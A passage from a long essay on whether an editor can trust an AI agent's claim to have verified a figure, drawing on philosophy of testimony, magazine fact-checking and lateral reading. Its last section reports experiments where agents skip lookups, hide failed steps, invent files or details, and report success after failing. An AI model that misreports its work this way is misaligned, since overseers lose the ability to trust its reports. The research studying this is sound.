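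On the assurance view, the editor therefore has to look for a person who stands behind "I checked the agency's data". Butlin and Viebahn note that people can use AI systems to generate assertions on their own behalf. If a researcher at the magazine runs the agent and forwards the report under her own name, she has given an assurance, and the editor can hold her to it. If nobody has done this, the editor has no assurance, though the sentence may still be evidence.

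### Whether an agent's report is testimony

Most theories of testimony exclude machines. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) finds three assumptions behind this: a testifier must intend to tell somebody something, must be the kind of thing that people can judge as rational and responsible, and must be something people can trust in the sense that it could betray them, as a friend could but a bridge couldn't. Goldberg, for instance, observes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program. Fricker calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go furthest, arguing in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the outputs have no literal meaning because models lack the necessary intentions.

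Yet Fricker accepts that a passenger who discovers that a machine made the announcement still has good grounds to believe it. Freiman objects that theories built around humans leave no good way to describe such beliefs. They don't quite fit the theory of instruments either, since a chatbot gives a sentence rather than a sign to interpret, such as a thermometer reading.

Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". A person gains knowledge through it if an AI system's output states or implies something true, no other human is directly involved in delivering it, and she takes it in much as she would a human's statement. Freiman leaves responsibility for the output's truth with the people and institutions behind the system.

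As worded, these conditions include no test of reliability, so a reader who believed one of the eleven lucky answers in Bronder's experiment would count as having gained knowledge by AI-testimony. An output's resemblance to a human statement may also explain why people believe it, but that resemblance doesn't justify the belief.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people who base decisions on AI outputs already treat them as evidence, and so should evaluate them by the same procedures in every domain. The paper is about what AI systems say about their inner states, but its argument also applies to what they say about their checks. An editor who relies on an agent's figures should also consider its account of how it got them, though she may find that account weak.

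### The usual ways of judging a source

Magnus examines five methods that people use to judge unfamiliar sources and argues that none of them works on chatbots. The simplest is to rely on a source's authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot have authority, because it produces text without regard to whether the text is true.

Style is no better a guide, because a language model can learn to write like a physicist without learning physics, while a person who writes that way has usually learned some. Readers cannot safely accept an answer because it sounds plausible, since a chatbot does not indicate when it is guessing. They can still reject absurd answers. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", it once said that the thesis was named after James, Popper and Lewis.

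Another method is to test a source on familiar questions and, if it answers well, trust it on slightly less familiar ones. This works with a human expert because her knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the questioner's does. ChatGPT, however, could give a good account of inductive risk, which philosophers of science often discuss, and then a terrible one of the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of papers use. The last method is to compare several sources, but Magnus thinks consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one.

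Magnus was writing about the chatbots of 2023, and part of the argument doesn't apply to agents with tools. Magnus says reliable citation takes "ordinary database operations", which agents can now carry out. If an agent opens the transit agency's table, its answer can rest on the table's authority. But the editor must first know that the agent opened it, and the earlier difficulties apply to that claim too. "I checked the agency's data" is just as fluent and plausible when false, and an agent that gets many ridership figures right may still misreport how it got them.

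### The report as an instrument reading

The editor could stop treating the agent as a speaker. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* (Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues) describes beliefs based on machine-learning output as a type of instrumental belief, the kind people form by reading a thermometer, but notes that a chatbot also answers follow-up questions and challenges. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe and connects it with how people learn from scientific instruments.

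People trust a thermometer because its readings have matched the temperature, not because they think it is sincere. On this view, an agent's "I checked" is like a thermometer reading. The editor needs to know how often the agent says this when it has checked and how often when it hasn't, and she can find out without settling any questions about its beliefs or intentions.

Unlike a good thermometer, however, a chatbot may not behave consistently from one day to the next. Magnus doubts that any single reliability figure for a chatbot means much, because accuracy varies with the topic and the question's wording, and developers may change the system between uses. An overseer can reduce this problem by measuring one version of a model in one harness on one kind of task, and measuring again when any of these changes. This gives her a usable figure, though it applies much more narrowly.

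A thermometer's reading also always depends on the temperature, whereas an agent can write "I checked" without having checked. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) uses two conditions from the theory of testimony, reference and causation, to decide when a machine's report about itself is evidence. The paper is about models' statements about their own consciousness, but the conditions also suit reports of checks. "I checked the agency's data" should refer to a definite event, such as opening a particular table, and that event should have helped cause the sentence. The tool results that models made up in Gurram's study fail the second condition.

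A trace kept by the harness is more like a thermometer reading than the agent's own statement is, so an overseer who takes the instrument view seriously will read the trace first.

### Reasoning about the agent as if it were a person

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, thinks new categories such as Freiman's do little to settle when people should rely on AI and can exclude cases that matter. If a student generates several essays with language models and hands one in, her professor may learn something from it, but it might not count as AI-testimony because a human selected it.

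Bell prefers to reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one. He adapts a rule from the philosopher Mary Hesse for deciding when a conclusion about the human also applies to the machine. The two must have similar observable properties, and those properties must be what gives the human the feature of interest, such as deserving deference. There must also be no known difference between human and machine that would prevent those properties from giving the machine the same feature.

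The similarities Bell lists include a track record and competence in a subject. The differences include sincerity and exposure to the consequences of being wrong. He argues that these differences often don't matter, for example when someone must choose between two AI systems and can compare their records.

"I checked the agency's data" is a harder case. When a research assistant says this, the editor believes her largely because she remembers what she did and would be embarrassed or lose her job if it proved false. An agent may lack that memory and those incentives, so it doesn't follow that the editor should believe an agent that says the same thing.

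Bell suggests changing the imagined human when the comparison fits poorly. For a medical AI with a flat manner, he suggests imagining a nurse without the usual emotional responses. The editor could imagine an assistant who reads tables well, loses nothing if a report is false, and sometimes writes "checked" because such reports usually include the word. She could still employ this assistant, but she would ask for the calculation every time.

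### The agent as listener and speaker

An agent is also a listener, because it gets the ridership figures from the transit agency before it reports them to the editor. In a case described by Lackey, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. Kevin tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn, which is true and which Kevin knows. Quinn believes it but doesn't seem to know it, because he would have believed Kevin whatever the evidence. An agent that accepts every page it opens is in Quinn's position. Even if it reports what a page says with perfect accuracy, the editor gets a figure that nobody has assessed.

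An agent can also assess a source well but report it badly. For example, it might notice that the agency has marked the December count as provisional and allow for this in its reasoning, but leave the caveat out of its report. The editor reads only "I checked the agency's data" and prints the figure as final.

The agent has to choose and read its sources soundly and also report faithfully what it did. If it does the first 95 percent of the time and the second 90 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, it does both in about 86 percent of cases. Perfect handling of sources would raise that only to 90 percent. A reductionist would therefore want the agent to have reasons for trusting the table, and the editor to have reasons for trusting the agent.

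*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar division without attributing beliefs or intentions to the system. It requires competence and responsiveness to the needs of the people who rely on the output. It also draws on the philosopher Edward Craig, for whom a good informant has to give some detectable sign that people can rely on her. An agent that reports "I checked the agency's data" gives hardly any such sign. If it reports "I added up the monthly boardings for 2024 and 2025 and got 40.0 and 44.8 million," the editor can look up the figures and has a good chance of finding out if the agent misread the table or never opened it.

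### Why people believe experts they never audit

Few people check what human experts tell them either. Patients take prescriptions without reading the clinical trials, so it may seem unfair to ask more of an agent than of a doctor.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople can be justified in deferring to an expert whose reasoning they can neither carry out nor assess. In Bell's reconstruction, Amber Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions for such deference to AI systems whose workings nobody can readily explain. Her minimum conditions include that neither humans nor more transparent systems have done the task on the same scale, and that transparent systems cannot practically do it. The ridership check meets neither condition, since a spreadsheet can add up 24 monthly counts with every step visible. An agent that checks thousands of varied claims a day might come closer to meeting them.

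Patients can trust a doctor without checking her competence themselves partly because other people have done some of the checking. Examiners have tested her competence, colleagues know her reputation, and a medical board can take away her licence. These grounds for trust have varied over time. Freiman cites the historian Steven Shapin, who found that scientists in seventeenth-century England relied on the word of gentlemen, who were supposedly free of the economic pressures that might tempt a merchant to lie.

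Sanctions are the support that agents most clearly lack. After ChatGPT said the invented court cases were real, the judge fined two lawyers. Courts can also pursue developers, but when many people have contributed to a system, it is hard to assign blame for one false sentence. A developer can train a model not to make false reports, and this may partly serve the same purpose as fear of punishment in people. But the training can only discourage the kinds of false report that it detects, and the editor has no control over it.

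An agent's known competence gives only partial reason to trust its word. *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, a philosophy thesis, argues that language models can in limited circumstances be credible experts but not credible standard testifiers. The editor might likewise have good evidence that an agent reads tables well but much less evidence that it tells the truth about whether it read one. In Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that the fact that an expert wrote a text is evidence that its view deserves thought, and stronger evidence than if a language model had generated it. Similarly, when an expert stands behind a figure, the editor gains some evidence that it is worth printing, and gains less when an agent writes about it, because an agent will usually write about whatever figure it is given.

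Reputation may be easier to establish for an agent than for a person. In *Credible LLMs*, Löschke proposes judging language models by their credibility instead of their trustworthiness. An overseer can gather evidence of credibility quickly by giving an agent a hundred claims that she already knows to be true or false, then reading its traces. Few doctors would agree to be tested this way. Many people also use the same model, so users in one office can warn others about a failure. But a new version may behave differently under the same name.

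The comparison also makes humans look better than they are. Some psychologists have found that people are poor at telling when a speaker is wrong or lying, so trust in experts may often depend more on institutions than on judgements of character. Where those institutions are weak, people usually trust unaudited experts too much.

A listener need not set aside her own doubts, even when the speaker's reputation is deserved. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's word replaces a listener's other reasons for or against a claim. Lackey objects that this would justify a churchgoer in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who says that women are inferior to men. Lackey would have the listener weigh the authority's word together with her other reasons. If the editor knows that the city replaced its door sensors in January 2025, she should keep asking about them after the agent reports that the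 figure is verified.

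## How journalists and fact-checkers verify

Editors have long had to decide how far to trust other people's reports, and journalists have written down some of their answers as rules. Kovach and Rosenstiel explain the thinking behind these rules in a well-known account, *The Essence of Journalism Is a Discipline of Verification*. They argue that people misunderstand objectivity in journalism. Those who first called for it assumed that journalists were biased, and wanted them to test information consistently and openly so that their biases would do less damage. In this original sense, "the method is objective, not the journalist." Kovach and Rosenstiel's method has five rules: never add anything that was not there, never deceive the audience, be open about methods and motives, rely on your own original reporting, and exercise humility.

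If trust rests on the method, the magazine editor needs to know whether her agent followed a method she can inspect, rather than whether it is sincere. Kovach and Rosenstiel also warn that a neutral tone without such a method behind it is "a veneer covering something hollow".

### Checking every word

Magazines developed the most thorough version of this method. *The New Yorker* checks every word it publishes, including poems, fiction and captions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *how fact checking and reporting mix* (2020). In *Vaunted*, an article about the magazine's checking department, Helfand (2025) admits that he turned the article in with 79 errors. His colleague spends perhaps a dozen hours on the phone with him checking it. New checkers begin by printing out a piece and underlining all the facts, which leaves lines under almost every word, according to the article.

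For *Where Do Facts Matter?* (2018), Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin interviewed the editors in charge of checking at 11 prominent American magazines. The writer gives the checker notes, recordings, documents and the contact details of everyone quoted. The checker then goes back to the documents and the people and in effect reports the story again. Checkers usually don't read quotations back to people, because that invites them to rewrite what they said, but they do ask about the facts in the quotations. They also compare quotations with the interview transcripts to make sure nobody has combined separate remarks into one.

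Underlining prevents a checker from approving a whole sentence after testing part of it. Suppose a magazine plans to print "Bus ridership rose 12 percent in 2025 as passengers returned for the new timetable." An agent that adds up the monthly counts has tested the percentage and the year, but not whether passengers returned because of the timetable.

Checkers find most of the problems in explanations of this kind. Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin describe a study by Susan Shapiro, who spent five weeks in 1986 and 1987 watching 13 checkers work on 15 stories at three magazines. She sorted the points they stopped to check into four groups, from clearly objective matters to subjective ones such as generalisations and inferences from data.

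| Type of point | Share of points checked | Share the checkers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly objective | 16% | 80% |
| Relatively objective | 35% | 78% |
| Less objective | 24% | 53% |
| Subjective | 25% | 43% |

Multiplying these figures shows that a checker who looked only at the clearly objective points would have found about 9 percent of the problems. A checker who also looked at the relatively objective ones would have found about 30 percent. Peter Canby, the longtime head of checking at *The New Yorker*, told Columbia Journalism Review that his department worries most about "fact-based opinions" and that checkers speak up when an argument leaves out something essential.

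### Primary documents and second sources

Reporters learn early not to treat a published report as a source. Nieman Reports' *The Elements of Journalism*, a review of Kovach and Rosenstiel's book, describes a television correspondent who, about to go on air, asked a young assistant when a defendant would have been eligible for parole. The assistant made some calls and got an answer. When the correspondent asked for her source, she proudly named the local newspaper, and the correspondent sent her back to call court officials who knew the case.

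The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) requires its members to follow a similar rule. The network belongs to the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation, and certifies groups that check claims by politicians and other public figures. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* lists 31 criteria, and Poynter reports that outside assessors review each group's compliance every year.

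The criteria on evidence require fact-checkers to identify the source of all significant evidence in enough detail for readers to repeat the work, unless this would endanger a source. Fact-checkers must use the best available primary source, or explain why they used a secondary one. They must check each key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. They must also disclose any interests that might have influenced their sources, and present the evidence for and against their conclusion.

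For the ridership claim, an agent following these criteria would check the monthly counts and then another source, such as fare revenue. Read literally, the criteria require more than one named source but don't require the sources to be independent, so the newspaper article that repeated the press release could count as the second. The requirement to prefer primary sources closes much of this gap, because the agent would have to explain why it was citing a newspaper.

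### Circular reporting

Circular reporting, in which copies of a claim are mistaken for independent sources, can begin with a single person. For example, websites and newspapers often repeat that the average American home contains 300,000 items. A guide for reporters from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) uses this figure to show how to trace a claim. A reporter limits a web search to dates before the claim became news, then moves the limit back year by year until the topic fades from the results. The search leads to Regina Lark, a professional home organiser. The next step is to look for earlier occasions when she might have given the figure.

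Lark has presumably seen more cluttered homes than most people, but establishing a national average requires counting the contents of a sample of homes. Ten pages could all repeat her number without saying where they got it, so an agent has to trace the figure on each page back to someone who was in a position to know.

A claim can also be repeated in sources that look more reliable than the one it came from. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) describes a history textbook for fourth-graders in Virginia which stated that thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy, including two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. No evidence supports this. Jackson died in May 1863, and the only Confederate order on drafting Black soldiers was issued seventeen days before Robert E. Lee's surrender in April 1865. The textbook's author told the *Washington Post* that she had done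 her research on the internet, including on the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans. Once the book was published, anyone checking the claim could have found it in a school textbook.

### Photographs, videos and web pages

A photograph or video can be genuine and still not show what its caption describes. Wardle, in *Verifying User-Generated Content*, a chapter of the *Verification Handbook* for journalists and aid workers, tells them to assume at first that such material is false and to establish four things:

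1. Provenance: is this the original piece of content?
2. Source: who uploaded it?
3. Date: when did someone create it?
4. Location: where did they create it?

A later list from the training organisation First Draft adds the uploader's motivation.

Journalists and fact-checkers check a video's provenance first because people often download videos and upload them again as their own. For example, the US Senate Intelligence Committee released a playlist of 13 YouTube videos that it had used to look for evidence about the 2013 chemical attack on East Ghouta in Syria. Several came from a channel that regularly republishes other people's footage. Félim McMahon of the news agency Storyful then tracked down the originals.

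Journalists try to reach the person who filmed the video and ask where they were standing, what else they could see and what kind of camera they used. They can check the answers against street-level maps and data the camera stored in the file. Weather records can help check the date. A person who wasn't there will struggle to answer these questions, and Wardle reports that asking them often leads people to admit they didn't film the video.

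The four checks rarely all give a clear answer, so Wardle objects to treating verification as yes or no. An editor may decide to use a video after confirming where it was filmed but not the date, as long as she tells the audience what she has and hasn't confirmed. An agent could do the same for the ridership figure by reporting separately that the table is the agency's own, that it covers only buses, and that it does not show whether the December count is final.

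Human rights investigators also need to document and preserve what they find, because a video may disappear from the internet years before a court hears the case. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, explains how to do this.

Investigators begin their record with the search, writing down the question, the facts they already have, their assumptions and what they don't know. They then note which search terms and search engines led to each relevant item. To save a web page for possible use in court, they should at a minimum record its address, its source code and an image of the full page with the date and time. They should also note who collected it and from which computer, and calculate a hash value, a short code derived from a file's contents that will no longer match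 if anyone alters the file.

Investigators leave the original copy untouched and analyze duplicates. They log who has had control of the item, when, and what each person did with it. Lawyers call this record the chain of custody.

Preserving the page lets somebody else repeat the check. If the transit agency revises its December count in March, the live table will no longer show 12 percent, and the editor will need the saved copy to find out whether the agent misread the table or the agency changed it. Preservation does not make the page accurate, however. A matching hash value shows that the file has not changed since the investigator saved it, and the protocol treats verification as a separate stage in which investigators examine the source, the file and the content.

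### Leaving the page to judge it

Before applying any of these rules, a checker has to decide which pages deserve attention. Wineburg and McGrew compared how ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University did this. Each participant thought aloud while evaluating live websites and could go anywhere on the internet.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students had up to ten minutes to judge two articles about bullying in schools. One was on the website of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians wouldn't choose between them,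 and 60 percent of the students chose the College.

In another task, the participants looked at minimumwage.com, which argues against raising wages and describes itself as a project of a nonprofit research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
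| Mean score for judging the Academy's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean score for judging minimumwage.com, before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Share who traced minimumwage.com to the firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time taken by those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The historians did worse even though they examine sources for a living. Most stayed on the website they were judging and relied on what they found there. Seven of the ten mentioned the College's references, several of which were to respected journals. But a fringe group can cite a respected journal as easily as a mainstream one, so the references hardly helped to tell the two apart. Students trusted the logo, the layout and the absence of advertisements.

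The fact-checkers left the College's front page after 32 seconds on average and looked for what others had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the checkers opened new tabs across the top of the browser instead of reading down the page. One checker took a little over two minutes to investigate the minimum-wage article. She spent six seconds on it before looking up the institute behind it. She found a website that called the institute a front group, then followed that site's citation to a radio story about a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had an office.

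Leaving a page to check it only helps if the search finds other sources. One historian typed the site's name into a search engine as separate words and got a full page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate. She added the word "conservative" with a question mark, got nothing more useful, and went back to reading the site. An agent that searches for the wording of a press release can likewise end up with results that come from the organisation that issued it.

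The groups were small, and two of the three sites looked more neutral than they were, which favours people who look for information elsewhere. But the fact-checkers also recognised the genuine professional body as credible, so they weren't simply suspicious of everything.

Lateral reading is better for checking who is behind a claim than for checking the claim itself. An agent that looked up the transit agency would learn that it was a real public body, but the press office could still have got the sum wrong. First Draft's *Verifying Online Information* makes this point with the false 2016 headline that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump. A journalist could investigate who ran the website and how far the article had spread, but should first check whether the Pope had endorsed anyone.

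### What reporters check in practice

Working reporters follow these standards unevenly. In 2013, Ivor Shapiro and three colleagues published interviews with 28 Canadian newspaper journalists, who each reconstructed how they had verified one of their stories. The journalists were more careful with names, numbers and other concrete details than with some other kinds of statement, which they often reported on one person's word.

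Poynter (2013) reports that nearly all the reporters asked people to spell their names, but few checked what people said about their own past, sometimes because they had no practical way to do so. Some recorded and transcribed every interview, while others rarely used a recorder. The researchers concluded that reporters check small facts that are easy to check, but often don't check "a larger but greyer assertion" unless it could lead to a libel suit. Susan Shapiro's magazine checkers found problems most often in this second kind of statement.

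Ivor Shapiro and his colleagues described verification as a "strategic ritual", meaning that it helps set journalists apart from other people who publish information. In an email to Hong (2013), he called it a "discipline of compromise". Rosenstiel replied that the interviews supported his own book's claim that journalists want to be accurate but lack standard routines for it. The researchers acknowledged that they relied on the journalists' accounts of what they had checked and could not verify them. Susan Shapiro's study is stronger evidence on this point, because she watched the checkers at work.

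Barnoy and Reich (2019), in *The When, Why, How and So-What of Verifications*, compared news items that reporters had verified with items they hadn't. They describe reporters as anti-reductionists, who rely on a source unless they have a reason to doubt it. Reporters decide whether to verify mostly by weighing risk and opportunity. The newspaper reporter who printed the 12 percent figure behaved as this research would predict, since the number was believable and nobody was likely to sue over it.

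Lack of time explains much of the rest. Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin studied 11 magazines with reputations for careful checking in print. Three did not check web-only articles at all, five checked only the long investigations among them, and three used a shorter process that focused on details such as names and dates. One editor called it "a question of triage". Another said their magazine had given up its old rule of three good sources for every fact, even in print.

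Fact-checking organisations are more consistent, at least about clear cases. In a 2018 study, Chloe Lim found that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker rarely checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well about obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less about statements in between. In 2023, Sian Lee and colleagues found only one conflicting verdict among 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had rated, after allowing for small differences between the ratings. However, two organisations that agree could share a mistake if they consulted the same documents.

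Claims in the middle are hard partly because no single document settles them. *Anatomy of a fact check*, an ethnographic study of people who check political claims, found that checkers sometimes have to rely on how well the available facts fit together. The checker is then comparing the claim with facts she has gone out and found, rather than just judging whether it sounds plausible. If an agent reports that a claim fits the evidence, the editor can ask it to list the evidence.

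### Which standards an agent can follow

An agent can follow three of these standards unchanged: use the primary source, disclose the method and keep a copy. It might write, "On 3 March I downloaded the agency's table of monthly boardings and added up the boardings for each year. The total rose 12 percent, from 40.0 million in 2024 to 44.8 million in 2025. I have attached a copy of the table. I did not find a second source." A fact-checker could publish that explanation with few changes.

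Some of the work may be easier for an agent than for a person. The Berkeley Protocol doesn't require investigators to record every search result, because that would take too long, but a harness can save them all automatically. An agent can also go through an article line by line, perhaps fast enough for the websites that magazines leave unchecked. Recognising what needs checking is the difficult part. Editors told Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin that interns can check spellings and dates and still miss a doubtful assumption that the whole story depends on. If an agent catches every misspelt name, an overseer still shouldn't conclude that it will notice such an assumption.

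Calling people needs more adaptation for an agent. IFCN signatories try to contact whoever made a claim and ask for the supporting evidence, but they can proceed without a reply. An agent can email the transit agency, but asking "Is the 12 percent figure correct?" invites the press office to repeat the claim. Asking which table and which months the agency used gives the agent something to test. People might also reply differently to a machine, or not at all. On the telephone, a good checker can hear hesitation and follow it up, so for a sensitive story the agent could prepare the questions and leave the call to a journalist. The agent's report should state whether anyone contacted the agency, since "the agency did not dispute the figure" would mislead the editor if nobody had asked.

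Other standards work only if a person is answerable for them. The Catalan Association of Journalists' *Code of Ethics of Catalan Journalism* (2025) defines a journalist as a person with the necessary training or experience, and expects journalists to accept its ethical commitments whether they work for a newspaper or on their own platform. When magazines skip their usual checks online, they rely on this personal responsibility instead. One editor told Sivek and Bloyd-Peshkin that whoever's name is on a post should be responsible for it, and that "you cross your fingers". An agent has no professional reputation to lose, so an editor who relies on its self-checking lacks even that protection.

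Someone also has to be responsible for corrections. The IFCN requires its members to correct mistakes openly and try to ensure that readers see the corrected version. An agent that finished its work in January will miss a later revision to the transit agency's December count unless someone arranges for it to check again.

In its 2023 guidance on generative AI, the Associated Press told staff to treat anything such a tool produces as unvetted source material. Under that rule, an agent's statement that it has verified a figure is treated roughly like a tip. Someone at the magazine still has to check the figure against the table, or take responsibility for printing it unchecked.

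## Experiments on whether agents run the checks they could run

An editor deciding how much of an agent's checking to repeat needs to know how often agents skip checks they could have run, and what they report when they skip them. Researchers have measured both by giving agents tasks where the right check is known, then comparing what each agent reported with what it did.

### A lookup that would have settled the question

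Bronder's puzzles test whether a model skips a single check it needs to make. In one of them, the winner must be the only person in a table who meets three conditions. Lucas has a YES for all three. Emma has a YES for the first and third, but her second entry is missing. Under the prompt's rules, the model must treat a missing entry as unknown and may not guess. It is allowed one lookup, and the prompt gives the location of Emma's missing entry. Lucas wins if that entry is NO, but if it is YES, both candidates qualify and there is no single winner. Qwen3-32B noted in its reasoning that a YES would give two qualifiers, but it then decided that Emma shouldn't count because it couldn't confirm her entry, and it named Lucas without looking anything up.

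In the largest experiment, Bronder ran Qwen3-32B twice on each of 256 new puzzles. The model made the lookup in 469 of the 512 runs. In 33 runs, about 6 percent, it named a winner that the visible table did not establish. Those runs came from 31 puzzles, and on 29 of them the model made this error in only one of its two runs. An overseer who sees an agent check once on a prompt therefore can't assume that it will check next time. A Gemma 4 model, given the same puzzles in its own prompt format, made the lookup in all 512 runs.

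Each puzzle has two hidden versions that look identical to the model. In one, the missing entry makes the obvious candidate the winner, and in the other it leaves no single winner. A model that answers without the lookup can't distinguish them, so the same answer is a lucky guess in one version and an error in the other. As the first section explained, Bronder's program tries every value the missing entry could take to test whether an answer is supported, so it doesn't need the hidden value. For the bus figures, the equivalent test would be whether everything the agent has read is compatible with a 7 percent rise as well as a 12 percent rise. If so, the agent has not verified the 12 percent figure, even if it is right.

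### New evidence compared with a second chance to answer

A model that skips a lookup might have ignored the result anyway. To test this, Bronder restored each of the 33 conversations exactly as it stood when the model gave its unsupported answer. He then continued each one three times with the same random seed. The lookup tool's replies in the three runs had the same length and format and differed by only one character.

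When that character showed that the table had no single winner, the model withdrew its claim in all 33 cases. It kept its answer in all 33 cases when the character supported the named candidate, and also in all 33 when the reply contained no value, although nothing then supported the answer. The improvement therefore came from the evidence, not the extra turn. Bronder varied the meaning of the characters between puzzles, so the model could not have succeeded by retracting whenever it saw a particular letter. With 33 cases, the true correction rate could still be as low as 91 percent.

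The 64 cases described in the first section tested an automatic rule. The rule lets the model answer, then makes the lookup and asks again only if the visible table doesn't support the answer. With 21 lookups, it raised the number of correct answers from 54 to 64. Limiting the lookups to wrong answers would have required the answer key.

Few real questions come with a complete list of the values a missing fact could take, so the rule would be hard to apply outside such puzzles. The experiments cover only two set-ups and two families of artificial tasks. The model, the prompt format and other details differed between the set-ups, so nobody can tell why Gemma always made the lookup. Bronder tested whether evidence makes the model withdraw a claim, but not whether evidence makes an overcautious model accept one. He worked alone, used AI models to help run the project and draft the paper, and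 has not yet released the raw records. However, he fixed the schedule and scoring in advance and reran nothing.

### Skipping a tool, ignoring it or adding to it

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) examines where tool use fails by giving 19 models 1,000 short questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. For 750 of the questions, the model needed a tool, and Soni made the tool return a different value from the one a model would probably remember. An answer that gave the remembered value showed that the model had not relied on the tool. The other 250 needed no tool.

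Soni sorted the failures on the 750 questions into three groups. The model might never call the tool, call it but leave the result out of the answer, or call it and add details the tool had not returned.

| Model | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented details | Used the tool properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 (best) | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 79.3% |
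| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (worst) | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 47.3% |
| Average of all 19 | 19.3% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 75.0% |

On average, skipping checks accounts for about three-quarters of the failures, which agrees with Bronder's finding that the model used evidence well once it had obtained it. Llama-3.1-8B is the main exception. It also called a tool on 98 percent of the questions that needed none, so a trace full of tool calls doesn't show that a model uses what the tools return.

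Two small models that Soni left out of the ranking made no clean tool calls. They sometimes began an answer with "Per" and the name of a tool, then supplied plausible values. The software that reads tool calls may partly explain why one of them made no clean calls.

*ToolFailBench* is a workshop paper by a single author, and newer models have replaced most of those it tested. Each question allowed only one round of tool use, so an agent could not go back and check later. The labels come from a vote among a fixed program and two language models, which agreed reasonably well but far from perfectly. Skipping a tool also differs from claiming to have used it, and other experiments measured such claims directly.

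### Failed steps missing from the report

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied what agents report when a step fails. They define an agent as deceiving "upward" when its final report indicates more success than its trace does. The term comes from employees who hide bad news from their managers. The definition doesn't require intent to mislead, so the word "deception" may suggest more than the experiment shows.

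They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something had gone wrong, and another model, GPT-5, judged whether the final answer mentioned the problem.

| What went wrong | Average share of runs that hid it | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file lacked the information needed | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| The file was unreadable, and the agent used a similarly named one | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
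| The agent had no tool to download the file | 72.0% | 30% to 97.5% |
| The file did not exist | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

In one medical task, an agent's log recorded "Dose found: None", but the agent then gave a specific dose with an explanation. When the file they had to download did not exist, agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as real in 45 percent of runs on average. GPT-5 often wrote a stand-in file too, but it labelled the contents as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest.

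Some of these rates are high because many tasks required one option from a list or a value in a fixed format, which left little room to report a broken tool. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the worst models, the share of runs in which the model hid the problem fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent, 95 to 72.5 percent, and 87.5 to 52.5 percent. Telling the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced concealment to between 25 and 50 percent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the experiment is better evidence about the conditions that encourage concealment than about current rates.

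In a smaller test of browser agents, a developer gave Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b four tasks on web pages, with 20 runs per task and model. After each run, a program checked the page against a condition the agent never saw. In 91 of the 160 runs the agent failed but reported success, and it never failed and said so. Both models always passed the login task but usually failed a counting task. In a separate test, Llama-3.3-70B logged in and correctly took the "Logout" link as a sign of success, but sometimes it then clicked the link and cited the reappeared "Login" link as proof that it had logged in. Its failure rate ranged from 10 to 60 percent between sessions, and its provider has since withdrawn it, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. One person designed, ran and scored everything, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often browser agents fail in general.

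When agents admit a failure, the admission is usually reliable. *AgentSWE* (2026) studied coding agents that build other agents. The trace or the delivered files contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent said that code worked or had passed a check, though the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. An agent can therefore run a sound check, change the work afterwards, and report the old result as if it still applied.

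### Long reviews that stop early

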